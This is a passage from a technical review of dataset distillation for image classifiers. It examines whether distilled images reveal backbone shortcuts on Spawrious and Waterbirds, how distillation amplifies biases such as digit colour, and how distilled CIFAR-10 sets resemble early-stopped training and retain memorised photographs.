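A classifier that relied only on backgrounds would label every test bulldog a dachshund and every corgi a bulldog. It would score 0%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Probes trained on all the real pictures scored 78.1% with DINO-v2, 50.4% with CLIP, 50.1% with EVA-02 and 35.8% with MoCo-v3.

Cazenavette and colleagues then distilled the training pictures into one image per breed. The DINO-v2 images show abstract but clear dogs of the right breeds. In the MoCo-v3 images, almost nothing is recognizable except the training backgrounds. The researchers take this as a sign that MoCo-v3 scored poorly because it relies on the background instead of the dog.

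The gradient formula makes this explanation plausible. If the training data contain only bulldogs in forests and corgis in deserts, and a backbone encodes breed strongly and background weakly, the average (breed, background) features might be (3, 1) for bulldogs and (−3, −1) for corgis. A probe that follows the difference between these averages has weights proportional to (3, 1). A bulldog in a desert has features (3, −1) and scores 9 − 1 = 8, which is positive, so the probe correctly classifies it as a bulldog. If the backbone instead encodes background strongly and breed weakly, the averages are (1, 3) and (−1, −3). The same bulldog then has features (1, −3) and scores 1 − 9 = −8, so the probe mistakes it for a corgi. The distilled images would exaggerate the dog in the first case and the background in the second.

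But the MoCo-v3 images suggest a stronger dependence on background than is consistent with the probes' accuracy. A probe that used only backgrounds would score close to zero, but the probe trained on the full dataset scored 35.8%. Even the probe trained on the four distilled images scored 32.7%, which is above chance by more than three times the reported spread. A probe with no information about dogs could score this high only if it confused backgrounds in a way that happened to give correct answers, such as taking mountains for forest. More likely, the parts of the images that look meaningless to a person contain some information about the breed.

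Cazenavette and colleagues also trained probes on four real pictures, one per breed, chosen in different ways. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the spread between runs.

| Training set | DINO-v2 | CLIP | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real pictures | 78.1 ± 0.1 | 50.4 ± 0.3 | 50.1 ± 0.4 | 35.8 ± 0.0 |
| Four distilled images | 80.8 ± 3.1 | 43.1 ± 6.4 | 36.5 ± 3.1 | 32.7 ± 2.3 |
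| Four real pictures closest to the class averages | 80.2 ± 2.7 | 44.8 ± 5.0 | 38.1 ± 3.3 | 30.5 ± 1.6 |
| Four random real pictures | 68.1 ± 8.1 | 46.2 ± 4.4 | 33.3 ± 5.3 | 31.8 ± 2.5 |

Distilled images easily beat real ones on ImageNet, but they have no clear advantage here. Four random real pictures also separate DINO-v2 from the other backbones. A picture of a bulldog in a forest contains both the dog and the trees whichever backbone processes it, so the difference in accuracy must come from the backbones. A few real pictures and a suitable test set are enough to show that MoCo-v3 does badly. The distilled images might also show why, which can't be determined from accuracy alone.

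The distilled images might also overstate the problem for EVA-02. Its distilled-data probe scored 13.6 points below its full-data probe, which would fit the idea that distillation tends to exaggerate biases in the data. But a probe trained on four real pictures did almost as badly, so the small size of the training set may be enough to explain the gap.

### Waterbirds

The second test used Waterbirds, a 2020 dataset of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The background nearly always matches the bird in the training images, but it matches for only half of each kind of bird in the test images. Full-data probes scored 95.5% with DINO-v2, 90.4% with EVA-02, 86.0% with CLIP and 74.3% with MoCo-v3, so DINO-v2 again came first and MoCo-v3 last.

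Probes trained on two distilled images scored 82.1% with DINO-v2, 78.0% with EVA-02, 77.9% with CLIP and 77.8% with MoCo-v3. On average, these figures are well above those for real pictures. However, 4,510 of the 5,794 pictures in the standard test set show land birds, so a probe that always answered "land bird" would score 77.8%. The MoCo-v3 probe scored exactly that in every run, and the CLIP and EVA-02 results are almost the same. These three probes may have learned next to nothing about birds or backgrounds. Accuracy for each combination of bird and background would show whether they had, but Cazenavette and colleagues give only the overall figures. They also ended training when accuracy on the test pictures stopped improving, which could favour a probe that always gave the more common answer.

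### Whether the MoCo-v3 images are hard to read for another reason

The paper visually compares distilled Spawrious images from only the best and worst of four backbones. It neither prints nor describes the images for the other two, CLIP and EVA-02, which would make a better test. If how visible the dog is reflects how much a model relies on it, the dogs in the CLIP and EVA-02 images should be about equally clear, because the two models' probes trained on the full dataset are almost equally accurate. Both sets should also fall between those of the best and worst backbones in clarity. Cazenavette and colleagues have put the distilled images from all four backbones in an online gallery. People who don't know which backbone produced which image could rate how visible the dogs are, and the ratings could then be compared with accuracy.

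Another possibility is that MoCo-v3's distilled images are hard for people to read whatever the data. Every backbone gives its distilled images a distinct style, even for ordinary photographs, and no one has measured how well people recognise the objects in them. Indirect evidence against a general failure is that the images MoCo-v3 produced from ImageNet-100 trained a DINO-v2 probe to 86.6% accuracy, not far below the 91.5% from DINO-v2's own images. They must therefore show the objects in a form that a different network can use, whether or not people can recognise them.

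MoCo-v3 can also tell dog breeds apart when the background doesn't reveal the breed. On Stanford Dogs, which has photographs of 120 breeds, its full-data probe scored 72.3%, and its distilled-data probe, trained on one image per breed, scored 69.6%. CLIP's full-data probe was only slightly better, at 76.9%. MoCo-v3's features therefore contain information about breeds. Its Spawrious score is low because the probe gives too much weight to the background when breed and background both predict the label.

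Corgis and Labradors appear in both collections, so they can serve as a control. If MoCo-v3's distilled corgi is recognisable when it comes from Stanford Dogs but not when it comes from Spawrious, the shortcut is a good explanation for the difference. If neither is recognisable, the backbone's style is enough to explain why. The paper prints the Stanford Dogs images only for DINO-v2. Another check would be to train a DINO-v2 probe on MoCo-v3's Spawrious images. If those images contain little but background, the probe's accuracy should fall far below 80.8%.

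The number of classes may also matter. Xia and colleagues compared images that match the differences between classes with images that match only the average of their own class. For ten kinds of fruit, the images based on differences looked fragmented and trained slightly worse probes (76.5% against 77.6%). For 100 classes, the two kinds looked similar, and those based on differences trained better probes (81.5% against 79.4%). Spawrious has only four classes, so its images might be fragmented for reasons unrelated to backgrounds. The number of classes can't be the only cause, since the DINO-v2 images are clear, but it may affect some backbones more than others.

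### How much of the look comes from the regulariser

Linear Gradient Matching has three components that make images smoother, more natural or more robust, and all affect what a person sees. The first is an image pyramid. The procedure stores each picture as nine layers, from a single pixel up to 256 by 256, and adjusts these layers rather than the picture's pixels directly. To form the picture, it enlarges the layers to full size and adds them together. It starts with the coarsest layer and adds a finer one every 200 steps. The second, colour decorrelation, adjusts the colours in a transformed space where the channels vary more independently. The third is augmentation. At each step, the procedure makes several copies of each image, flips and crops them, and adds noise, so that the copies have to work together as training data.

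Cazenavette and colleagues removed these components one at a time on ImageNet-100 and examined how the distilled image of a pineapple changed. The accuracies are percentages averaged over the four backbones.

| Version | Tested on the same backbone | Tested on the other three | Appearance of the pineapple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All components | 87.2 | 77.8 | Fairly realistic |
| No colour decorrelation | 86.5 | 76.4 | Oversaturated, with false blue |
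| No pyramid | 85.7 | 67.1 | Fine patterns, little coherence |
| No augmentation | 68.6 | 33.3 | Blobs of colour with a hint of shape |

Removing the pyramid turns a coherent picture into busy patterns, but accuracy falls by only 1.5 points on the same backbone and by 0.5 points on DINO-v2. The pyramid can therefore mislead a reader, much as the simplicity term in SimpleBits could. The backbone seems to recognise pineapples by shape when the pyramid is used and by fine texture when it isn't.

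*Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models*, by Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), makes the same point with a different method. It returns to the two-level problem that defines dataset distillation. Because only a linear layer is trained, an exact formula gives the probe that results from the synthetic images, and the procedure adjusts their pixels to lower that probe's loss on real pictures. The images are heavily textured and don't resemble natural ones, but probes trained on them averaged 68.2% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, against 67.8% for Linear Gradient Matching.

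On Spawrious, Peng and colleagues' probes scored 78.3% with DINO-v2, 42.7% with CLIP, 37.4% with EVA-02 and 33.2% with MoCo-v3. These scores are close to those from Linear Gradient Matching, so the backbones rank in the same order whether or not the method is designed to make readable images. Peng and colleagues conclude that distillation may retain the backbone's biases, and suggest combining different backbones or using objectives that reward robustness.

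Some components might favour backgrounds. For the first 200 steps, the pyramid has only its one-pixel layer, so each image is a single flat colour. White for snow or green for forest already helps to separate the breeds, but the shape of a muzzle can't appear until finer layers are added. Cropping may have a similar effect, because a small crop nearly always contains some background but often misses the dog's head. The same procedure still produced dogs with DINO-v2, so these components can't explain the MoCo-v3 images by themselves. They could, however, lead to images of backgrounds when a backbone encodes both features, and repeating the Spawrious distillation without the pyramid would show whether they do.

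Even the brightness of a distilled image can come from a setting. Xia and colleagues used an early version of the Linear Gradient Matching code, which brightened every picture by adding noise with an average of 0.5 instead of 0. They note that the distilled images would probably become darker to compensate. They also attribute some of the visible artefacts to chance differences between batches of real images. Their own method computes the class averages once, from all the data, and gives clearer images of dogs with a single augmented copy. Their main aim was to save memory, and the method needs about a tenth as much.

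### Transfer between models

Images distilled using one backbone can also train a probe for another. On ImageNet-1K, they tend to work better when the two backbones' features are more similar. To measure similarity, Cazenavette and colleagues found each picture's nearest neighbours in each backbone's features and computed the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. DINO-v2 and EVA-02 were the most similar pair, at 0.39, and CLIP and MoCo-v3 the least similar, at 0.18.

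They then used the distilled images from one backbone to classify test pictures with another, giving each test picture the label of the closest distilled image. Accuracy relative to a reference for each backbone ranged from 46.6% for CLIP images tested on MoCo-v3 to 95.5% for DINO-v2 images tested on EVA-02. For each backbone that produced images, the other three ranked in the same order by their similarity to it and by their relative accuracy with its images. Across all twelve combinations, the correlation between similarity and relative accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.83, although the combinations include only six different pairs of backbones.

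Compared with the dog pictures, this is better evidence that distilled images reflect something specific to a backbone, because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. It is still incomplete, because similarity is the same in both directions and so can't explain why CLIP images reached 69.5% on DINO-v2 while DINO-v2 images reached 77.2% on CLIP. The distillation method also matters. With the same two backbones, CLIP images from ImageNet-100 trained a MoCo-v3 probe to 61.6% using Linear Gradient Matching and to 72.0% using the method of Xia and colleagues. Real photographs chosen with CLIP as the closest to the class averages did better than either, at 74.7%. Part of the poor transfer between CLIP and MoCo-v3 therefore comes from the way the synthetic images are made.

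Images that are easier to read also tend to transfer better to other backbones. Removing the pyramid lowered accuracy on other backbones by more than ten points. The unnatural images that Peng and colleagues made with DINO-v2 gave 89.2% accuracy on DINO-v2 itself, but an average of only 50.9% on the other three backbones. Images made with DINO-v2 by Linear Gradient Matching averaged 80.9% on those three. This is probably because the regulariser suppresses patterns that only one backbone responds to. That helps when the images are used to train other models, but it may make them less useful for explaining one particular model, since patterns that affect only that model are part of what makes it different.

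### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Cazenavette and colleagues already knew that Spawrious linked breeds to backgrounds. In practice, the most useful explanation would reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of. Adebayo and colleagues tested other kinds of explanation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted artificial shortcuts in training pictures, confirmed that the trained models relied on them, and asked whether explanations would reveal the shortcuts to someone who didn't know what they were.

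They examined heat maps of important pixels, scores for human-defined concepts, and lists of the most influential training pictures. None was effective when the shortcut was unknown, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The heat maps also indicated a shortcut in models that didn't use it.

That study did not use distilled images, which have one advantage over heat maps. A heat map covers one picture at a time, whereas a distilled image collects what a whole class has in common, so a forest behind every bulldog should stand out. A blurred background would probably be as hard to find as before, because distilled images are hazy anyway. Distilled images also carry a risk of false alarms, because if MoCo-v3's images of dogs show mostly scenery even when the scenery is unrelated to the breed, a reader would report a shortcut that doesn't exist.

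The design of Adebayo and colleagues would apply to distilled images with few changes. Researchers would plant a different shortcut in each of several datasets, leave some datasets without any, and distil them all with the same backbone and regulariser. Readers who didn't know which shortcut, if any, each dataset contained would then describe anything they saw in the images besides the intended object. Distilling a set of 100 images takes about three hours on one GPU, according to Cazenavette and colleagues, so this step would not be a serious obstacle.

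## Coloured digits: distilled sets that exaggerate a bias in the data

In Spawrious, every training picture of a breed had the same kind of background, so a classifier could not learn from the data that backgrounds vary. Most real shortcuts have exceptions, and a classifier that sees enough of them can learn not to rely on the shortcut. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation*, tested what happens to such exceptions when a large training set is distilled into a few synthetic images.

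### One colour for each digit

The experiments used a version of MNIST in which each digit usually has its own colour. Most zeros are red, for example, and most fours are green. In the main version, 95% of the training digits follow this rule and the other 5% have random colours. The test set is unbiased, so a classifier that relies on colour will usually be wrong on it.

For comparison, Cui and colleagues also trained on digits whose colours were random throughout. The colour rule lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points in ordinary training on the full data. In training on ten distilled images per class, it lowered accuracy by more than 50 points, whether the images were made by distribution matching, trajectory matching, or gradient matching with augmentation. With distribution matching, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 19.6%.

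The problem is visible in the distribution-matching set, where all 100 distilled digits have their usual colour. Lu, Gu and colleagues (2024) looked at the two extremes in *Exploring the Impact of Dataset Bias on Dataset Distillation*. Distilled digits of the same class had completely different colours when no training digit followed the colour rule, and the same colour when every training digit did.

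### Why the exceptions disappear

Cui and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the set is small, with only ten images per class. When 5% of the images are exceptions, a random sample of ten zeros contains 0.5 exceptions on average and has about a 60% chance of containing none.

This can't be the whole explanation. A random sample of 100 digits would contain about five exceptions, and the chance of finding none is about 1%. The synthetic images in these experiments also started as random noise, not as a sample of real digits.

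A better explanation is that the loss function in distribution matching compares averages, which the usual colour dominates. Suppose that one feature measures redness and is 1 for a red zero and 0 for any other. If 95% of zeros are red, the average is 0.95. Ten synthetic zeros with a redness of 0.95 each match it exactly, and so do nine pure red ones and one with a redness of 0.5. Neither set contains a green zero. Real networks compute many features at once, so the match is never this simple, but the loss still does little to favour a set that includes a whole image in an unusual colour.

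The second reason is that networks learn colour easily. An image that carries the colour rule already lowers the loss substantially, so colour fills the few distilled images before the digit's shape does. This agrees with the evidence that distilled data mostly hold what networks learn early in training.

A small set of real pictures has the same weakness, however. Cui and colleagues also trained on ten random real digits per class and got 17.4%, slightly worse than with distribution matching. *FairDD* (Zhou, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests in which 90% of digits followed the rule. Ten random real digits per class gave 30.8%, distribution matching gave 25.0% and gradient matching gave 71.4%. Distillation therefore exaggerates the bias compared with the full data, but not always compared with a random sample of the same size.

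### Backgrounds and corrupted photographs

Cui and colleagues found a similar exaggeration when they pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs of places, so that T-shirts usually appeared in a bamboo forest and trousers in a living room. But when each class of CIFAR-10 photographs usually had its own kind of corruption, such as noise or blur, the bias harmed ordinary training more than it harmed training on distilled images. Cui and colleagues suggest this is because each distilled image blends many photographs, which blurs it anyway and cancels out the noise.

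Lu and colleagues varied the strength of the bias, using 50 distilled images per class. The table gives percentage accuracy on unbiased test images.

| Share of training pictures that follow the rule | 0% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coloured digits** | | | | | |
| Full data | 99.5 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 95.2 | 8.9 |
| Gradient matching | 97.3 | 93.8 | 86.9 | 65.1 | 0.2 |
| Gradient matching with augmentation | 98.1 | 97.3 | 95.3 | 84.3 | 1.4 |
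| Distribution matching | 97.4 | 94.0 | 74.2 | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| **Corrupted photographs** | | | | | |
| Full data | 73.8 | 67.1 | 55.0 | 37.3 | 24.6 |
| Gradient matching | 41.7 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 27.6 | 26.0 |
| Gradient matching with augmentation | 49.5 | 42.9 | 37.5 | 34.2 | 33.3 |
| Distribution matching | 52.3 | 47.5 | 42.1 | 38.2 | 36.7 |

The full-data model loses about 4 points at 95%, which agrees with the result of Cui and colleagues. The distilled sets differ greatly at that level, so how much a distilled set exaggerates a bias depends heavily on the distillation method.

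Distillation does weaken this bias. When every photograph followed the rule, all three distilled sets trained more accurate models than the full data did, by up to 12 points. So corruption didn't seem to do less damage to the distilled-data models only because they had less accuracy to lose.

### Distilled sets with less bias

Cui and colleagues reduced the bias by weighting the pictures in the averages. They first trained a separate network to place pictures with the same bias close together. They then gave low weights to pictures in crowded regions, such as red zeros, and high weights to isolated ones. Nobody had to specify that colour was the problem. With 50 images per class, this raised the accuracy of distribution matching on the coloured digits from 23.8% to 91.5%. With one image per class, accuracy rose only from 25.3% to 32.2%.

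Correcting the bias after distillation worked less well. The better of two existing methods for training on biased data reached only 53.7% on the same distilled digits, probably because none of those digits were exceptions to the bias that it could learn from.

Later methods use labels for the groups within each class, such as zeros of each colour. If a share $\pi_a$ of a class belongs to group $a$, and $\Phi_a$ is that group's average feature or gradient, ordinary distillation aims at $\sum_a \pi_a\Phi_a$. Zhou and colleagues match the synthetic images to every group separately, with equal importance. COBRA, which Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, first computes one common target for all the groups. In its standard form, this is their plain average,

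$$m=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\Phi_a,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of groups. With ten colours and 90% of zeros red, the target for redness falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

For squared distances, the two methods have the same optimum, because $\sum_a\|\Phi_a-s\|^2$ equals $|A|\,\|m-s\|^2$ plus a constant, where $s$ is the average of the synthetic images. COBRA usually gives better results with distribution matching, so the improvement must come from practical details, such as the effective size of each update.

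Moslemi and colleagues measure bias by comparing how often a model recognises members of the same class in different groups:

$$\max_{y,a,b}\big|P(\hat y=y\mid y,a)-P(\hat y=y\mid y,b)\big|.$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, $\hat y$ is the prediction, and $a$ and $b$ are two groups. A gap of 100 points means that the model always classifies some digit correctly in one colour and never in another. The next table gives this gap in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets, for distribution matching with ten images per class.

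| Test | Full data | Ordinary distilled set | Distilled set with COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 10.1 (97.7%) | 100.0 (26.2%) | 14.7 (94.1%) |
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 10.3 (97.7%) | 100.0 (20.3%) | 13.0 (94.5%) |
| UTKFace: age, compared by race | 43.6 (83.3%) | 54.2 (66.8%) | 38.3 (70.7%) |
| BFFHQ: age, compared by gender | 64.0 (72.7%) | 44.8 (65.1%) | 15.7 (69.5%) |

UTKFace and BFFHQ are collections of face photographs. In BFFHQ's training set, 99.5% of the young people are women and 99.5% of the old people are men. On BFFHQ, the full-data model has a larger gap than the model trained on the ordinary distilled set, which contradicts the general claim by Moslemi and colleagues that distillation amplifies any bias in the data. The distilled-data model tells young from old correctly only 65.1% of the time, so it may have learned too little about either age or gender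 to show a large gap. With 100 images per class, its gap grows to 63.5 points, close to the full-data model's gap, and COBRA reduces it to 7.9 points.

A corrected set is a worse guide to the data it came from. Ordinary distribution matching gives digits of the same class almost the same background colour, but COBRA varies their backgrounds. Someone who saw only the COBRA digits would not learn that background colour was linked to class in the training data. COBRA also needs group labels for at least some of the training pictures, so its user must already suspect the shortcut.

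### Whether the full-data model uses the shortcut

Exaggerating a bias can help a reader see it. Ten red zeros next to ten green fours make the colour rule obvious, but ten randomly chosen real zeros would do nearly as well, since nine or ten of them would be red. A distilled set is more useful when the shortcut is faint in any single photograph and becomes clear only when distillation strengthens it.

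But a shortcut that appears throughout the distilled images may have little effect on the full-data model. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models trained on digits distilled by distribution matching did very badly whether 95% or 100% of the training digits followed the colour rule. The full-data model scored 95.2% in the first case and 8.9% in the second. A reader who saw only red zeros could not tell which full-data model they came from.

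The same problem appears with different objects under the same rule. Zhou and colleagues put digits and pictures of clothing on coloured backgrounds that matched the class 90% of the time. They also measured the gap between background colours, this time averaged over classes. The small sets have 50 images per class.

| Training set | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 5.8 | 51.7 |
| Random real pictures | 99.8 | 98.5 |
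| Distribution matching | 97.9 | 99.7 |
| Gradient matching | 26.4 | 75.4 |

The full-data model relies on the background far more for clothing than for digits, perhaps because a shirt and a coat are harder to tell apart by shape than a 3 and a 7. Distribution matching hides this difference completely. Gradient matching exaggerates the bias in both cases but preserves some of the difference, probably because it gives extra weight to pictures the network currently gets wrong, which would include many of the exceptions.

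Moslemi and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect. They used CIFAR-10 photographs in which colour or greyscale usually went with the class, and added a constant colour shift to the pictures in the minority group. As they strengthened the shift, the distilled set became more biased, while the full-data model's dependence on the shortcut hardly changed. The gap rose from 61.0 to 68.2 points for models trained on ten distilled images per class, but stayed between 50.6 and 52.2 for the full-data model.

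Distilled images can also hide a shortcut that lowers a model's accuracy. When 95% of the corrupted photographs followed the rule, the full-data model lost about half of its accuracy. If Cui and colleagues are right that blending cancels the noise, someone looking at the distilled images would probably underestimate the corruption's effect on that model.

Making the distilled set larger does not reliably counter the bias. When Cui and colleagues increased it from 10 to 50 images per class, accuracy on the coloured digits rose from 27.3% to 68.5% for gradient matching with augmentation, but only from 19.6% to 23.8% for distribution matching. For trajectory matching, it fell from 47.7% to 33.9%.

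A better check is to test the full-data model and the distilled-data model on the same altered pictures. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026), a study of when networks stop relying on shortcuts, has a suitable design. Its training pictures have coloured borders that usually match the class. One test set has the matching border on every picture, another has no borders, and a third has the borders around plain grey, so only the colour indicates the class. A fourth set, with the wrong border on every picture, would show whether each model relies on colour or shape when the two disagree.

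If both models follow the wrong colour, the distilled images have exposed a shortcut that the full-data model uses. If only the distilled-data model does, distillation has exaggerated the colour bias. The comparison doesn't require an unbiased version of the training data, which rarely exists outside an experiment, but it does require a way to change the suspected feature without changing the object.

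## CIFAR-10 compared with real training: what distilled images leave out

The coloured digits followed a planted rule, so researchers knew which pictures were exceptions and could see that distillation lost them. Nobody knows beforehand what distillation might lose from ordinary photographs, so Yang and colleagues compared distilled versions of CIFAR-10 with the course of real training. They found that distilled images mostly contain what a network learns in roughly its first pass through the photographs.

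The distilled sets had ten images per class and came from one method in each of the four families: gradient matching, distribution matching, trajectory matching, and back-propagation through time (BPTT), which differentiates through training. The network had three convolutional layers with 128 filters each and trained for 300 steps, which is about one and a half passes over the real photographs.

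The original BPTT method started the optimisation from random noise, but Yang and colleagues started it from real photographs. Both starting points give the same accuracy on the same network, but images that start from noise come out almost uniformly grey, while those that start from photographs show visible objects. What a person recognises in a BPTT image therefore depends partly on its starting photograph.

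### Predictions that resemble early stopping

A model trained on distilled data could fall short of one trained on the full dataset in at least two ways. It might resemble a model trained on too few photographs, or one trained on all of them but stopped too soon. To find out which, Yang and colleagues counted the test images on which two models gave the same answer.

More accurate models agree more often because they are right more often. If two models make independent mistakes and are each right on 60% of pictures, they are both right on 36%. At 80% accuracy, they are both right on 64%. A fair comparison therefore needs models of similar accuracy.

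To test the first possibility, Yang and colleagues trained 520 models for 100 passes each on random subsets of 250 to 2,500 photographs. For each distilled set, they kept the 20 to 30 models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the distilled-data model's. To test the second, they trained on all the photographs and stopped at the step where accuracy was closest to the distilled-data model's. That step came early for every method, ranging from step 35 for gradient matching to step 130 for BPTT.

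With all four methods, the distilled-data model agreed considerably more with the early-stopped models than with the subset models. Its agreement with the early-stopped models fell within the range found among those models themselves, but its agreement with the subset models was unusually low by the same standard.

The early-stopped models have an advantage in this comparison because, like the distilled sets, they draw on all 50,000 photographs, while each subset model trained on only a few. Yang and colleagues added a comparison with 300 models that trained on all the photographs for 20 passes, but with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limited their accuracy. The distilled-data models still agreed more with the early-stopped ones, so access to all the photographs doesn't fully explain the result. The main result also held for two newer distillation methods and for two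 harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, although BPTT and gradient matching failed to produce usable sets on Tiny ImageNet.

### When a network learns to recognise distilled images

Two models can make similar predictions without having learned the same things. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a network on real photographs and tested it on the distilled images at every training step. By about step 150, it classified all the BPTT and trajectory-matching images correctly, and between 70% and 80% of the others. Accuracy on the distilled images then stopped improving, although accuracy on real test photographs kept rising. Yang and colleagues conclude that what the network learns after step 150 is not relevant to the distilled images.

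For BPTT and trajectory matching, this evidence is weaker than it looks. Accuracy can't rise above 100%, so it would have stopped improving whatever else the images contained. An ordinary photograph of a frog may also be easy to classify early in training, yet contain details that the network learns to use later. Testing the network on 100 typical real photographs would show how unusual the distilled images are in this respect.

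### Curvature

A better measure would keep changing after the network gives the right answer. Yang and colleagues used the curvature of the loss. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights. The gradient is then the slope, and the curvature is how quickly the slope changes. Curvature is high in a narrow valley and almost zero on a plain.

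A classifier with two classes shows why this relates to learning. Let $z$ be the score for the right class and $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ its probability. The loss is $-\log p$, and its first two derivatives are

$$\frac{d\ell}{dz}=-(1-p),\qquad \frac{d^2\ell}{dz^2}=p(1-p).$$

At $p=0.5$ the slope is −0.5 and the curvature is 0.25. At $p=0.99$ both have a magnitude of about 0.01. Once the network is confident and right about an image, further training on that image barely changes the network.

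A real network's loss has a curvature for every direction in which the weights can move. Yang and colleagues calculated the sum of these curvatures, called the trace of the Hessian matrix. A sum near zero can mean that the loss is flat, or that it forms a saddle, where upward and downward curvatures cancel out. To tell the two apart, they examined the separate curvatures at selected steps.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on real photographs and tracked the curvature of its loss on each distilled set. For BPTT and trajectory matching, the network started at a saddle point, passed through a region of high curvature and reached a flat region before step 300. By then, it had little left to learn from those images. For distribution and gradient matching, the curvature fluctuated too much to support the same conclusion, so this evidence covers only two of the four methods.

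As a check, Yang and colleagues took a network that had trained on real photographs for 300 steps and trained it for another 300 on each distilled set. The last column of the table gives the change in its accuracy on test photographs.

| Method | Step at which real training is equally accurate | Distilled images recognised by step 150 | Effect of further training on the distilled set |
|---|---|---|---|
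| BPTT | 130 | 100% | Gain of less than 2% |
| Trajectory matching | 90 | 100% | Gain of less than 2% |
| Distribution matching | 40 | 70–80% | Loss of 5–7% |
| Gradient matching | 35 | 70–80% | Loss of 5–7% |

The distribution-matching and gradient-matching images change the network for the worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra information in them is noise. Part of the decline might come from training on only 100 pictures of any kind. Repeating the test with 100 real photographs could show whether it does.

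They also measured curvature in a network trained on the BPTT images. Within 100 steps, the network reached a flat region of the loss on those images. The loss on the real photographs was still sharply curved at the same weights, which suggests that the photographs contained much that the network had not yet learned.

### Why common features come first

Bo, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Distillation via Spectral Filtering*, offer a way to see which features a distillation method favours. They consider a single linear layer that learns from fixed features by gradient descent. The features vary strongly in some directions and weakly in others, and a number $\lambda$ measures the strength of each direction. If the weights start at zero and the step size is $\alpha$, their formula implies that after $K$ steps the weight along a direction has reached this fraction of its final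 value:

$$1-(1-\alpha\lambda)^{K}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, a strong direction with $\lambda=5$ reaches 99.9% after ten steps. A weak one with $\lambda=0.1$ reaches only 10% by then and needs about 300 steps to reach 95%. A distilled set that reproduces only the first few steps will therefore contain the strong direction and very little of the weak one, even if both matter to the finished model.

Bo and colleagues associate strong directions with coarse colours and shapes, and weak directions with fine texture. Their analysis indicates that distribution and gradient matching favour the strong directions, while trajectory matching gives more weight to the weak ones. On Tiny ImageNet, distribution and gradient matching produced blurry images, and trajectory matching produced more detailed and varied ones. This agrees with the order of the methods in the table above, but even the trajectory-matching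 set trained a network only as accurate as one trained on less than half of the real photographs, each used once.

### Pixels that a screen can't show

Distilled images also differ from photographs in a way that a viewer may not notice. Pixel colour values in a photograph lie between 0 and 1, but distilled images contain values outside this range. When Yang and colleagues clipped the BPTT images to the valid range and trained on them again, accuracy fell from 58% to 44%.

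A screen can't show pixels brighter than white, so distilled images that contain them have to be clipped or rescaled for viewing. Clipped images train a much worse model than the one they are supposed to explain, and rescaled images have the wrong contrast. An experimenter could avoid the problem by keeping pixels within the displayable range throughout distillation, and would then know what accuracy the visible images support.

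Distilled images also combine badly with real ones. Yang and colleagues added up to 250 real photographs per class to the ten distilled images. This did not substantially improve accuracy, and adding between 2 and 50 per class could lower it. When they added photographs to ten random real ones instead, accuracy rose considerably. They found the same problem on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and with the two newer methods.

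A likely reason is that the optimisation tunes the distilled images to work together over one short training run, and real photographs change the weights in ways that disrupt it. A distilled image is therefore not simply a very informative photograph, but it does have something in common with photographs. Networks trained only on real pictures recognise most distilled images, and the influence analysis in the same paper links individual distilled images to recognisable kinds of picture.

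### Rare cases and memorised photographs

A network trained on the best of the four sets was about as accurate as one that had made two thirds of a pass through the real data. A model trained on the full data usually makes dozens or hundreds of passes. The distilled images therefore probably leave out features that it learns late, as well as rare kinds of picture and individual photographs that it memorises.

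Earlier work had already suggested that distilled images leave out rare and difficult pictures. Du, Shi and Zhou (2023), in *Sequential Subset Matching for Dataset Distillation*, divided real photographs into easy ones, whose loss falls quickly in normal training, and hard ones. Training on 50 images per class distilled by trajectory matching reduced the loss on the easy photographs but had little effect on the loss for the hard ones.

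The best evidence on memorised photographs comes from privacy research. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, gave 500 CIFAR-10 photographs wrong labels, which a network can reproduce only by memorising them. They trained many models, each on data that included about half of these photographs, then used a statistical attack to infer from each model's outputs which ones it had been trained on. At a false-alarm rate of one per thousand, the attack identified all the mislabelled photographs in the training data of full-data models, compared with the 0.1% that blind guessing would identify.

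For models trained on distilled sets, the attack's success depended on whether the mislabelled photograph had been used as a starting image for distillation. If it had not, the attack identified it in only 0.09% to 0.24% of cases, depending on the method, which is close to guessing. These sets had 1,000 images per class, so the low rate was not due to small set size. If the photograph had been a starting image, the rate was about 89% for distribution matching and for gradient matching with augmentation, but only 7% for ordinary trajectory matching. Zhao and Zhang attribute the lower rate to the fact that trajectory matching covers early and middle training, before a network has memorised such photographs.

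Even so, the finished trajectory-matching images looked almost the same as the photographs they started from. An odd object in a distilled image may therefore be left over from the starting photograph and have little to do with what the classifier learned. Repeating the distillation from different starting photographs would show which details recur.

Labels can also carry memorised information. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained a network on 3,830 sums in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. They stopped training when the network had memorised these sums but could not yet solve new ones. A second network then learned from some of the sums, using soft labels produced by the first. When the soft labels spread probability widely over the wrong answers, the second network could also solve memorised sums it had not seen,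 in some cases all of them. It did no better than the first network on sums outside the original 3,830.

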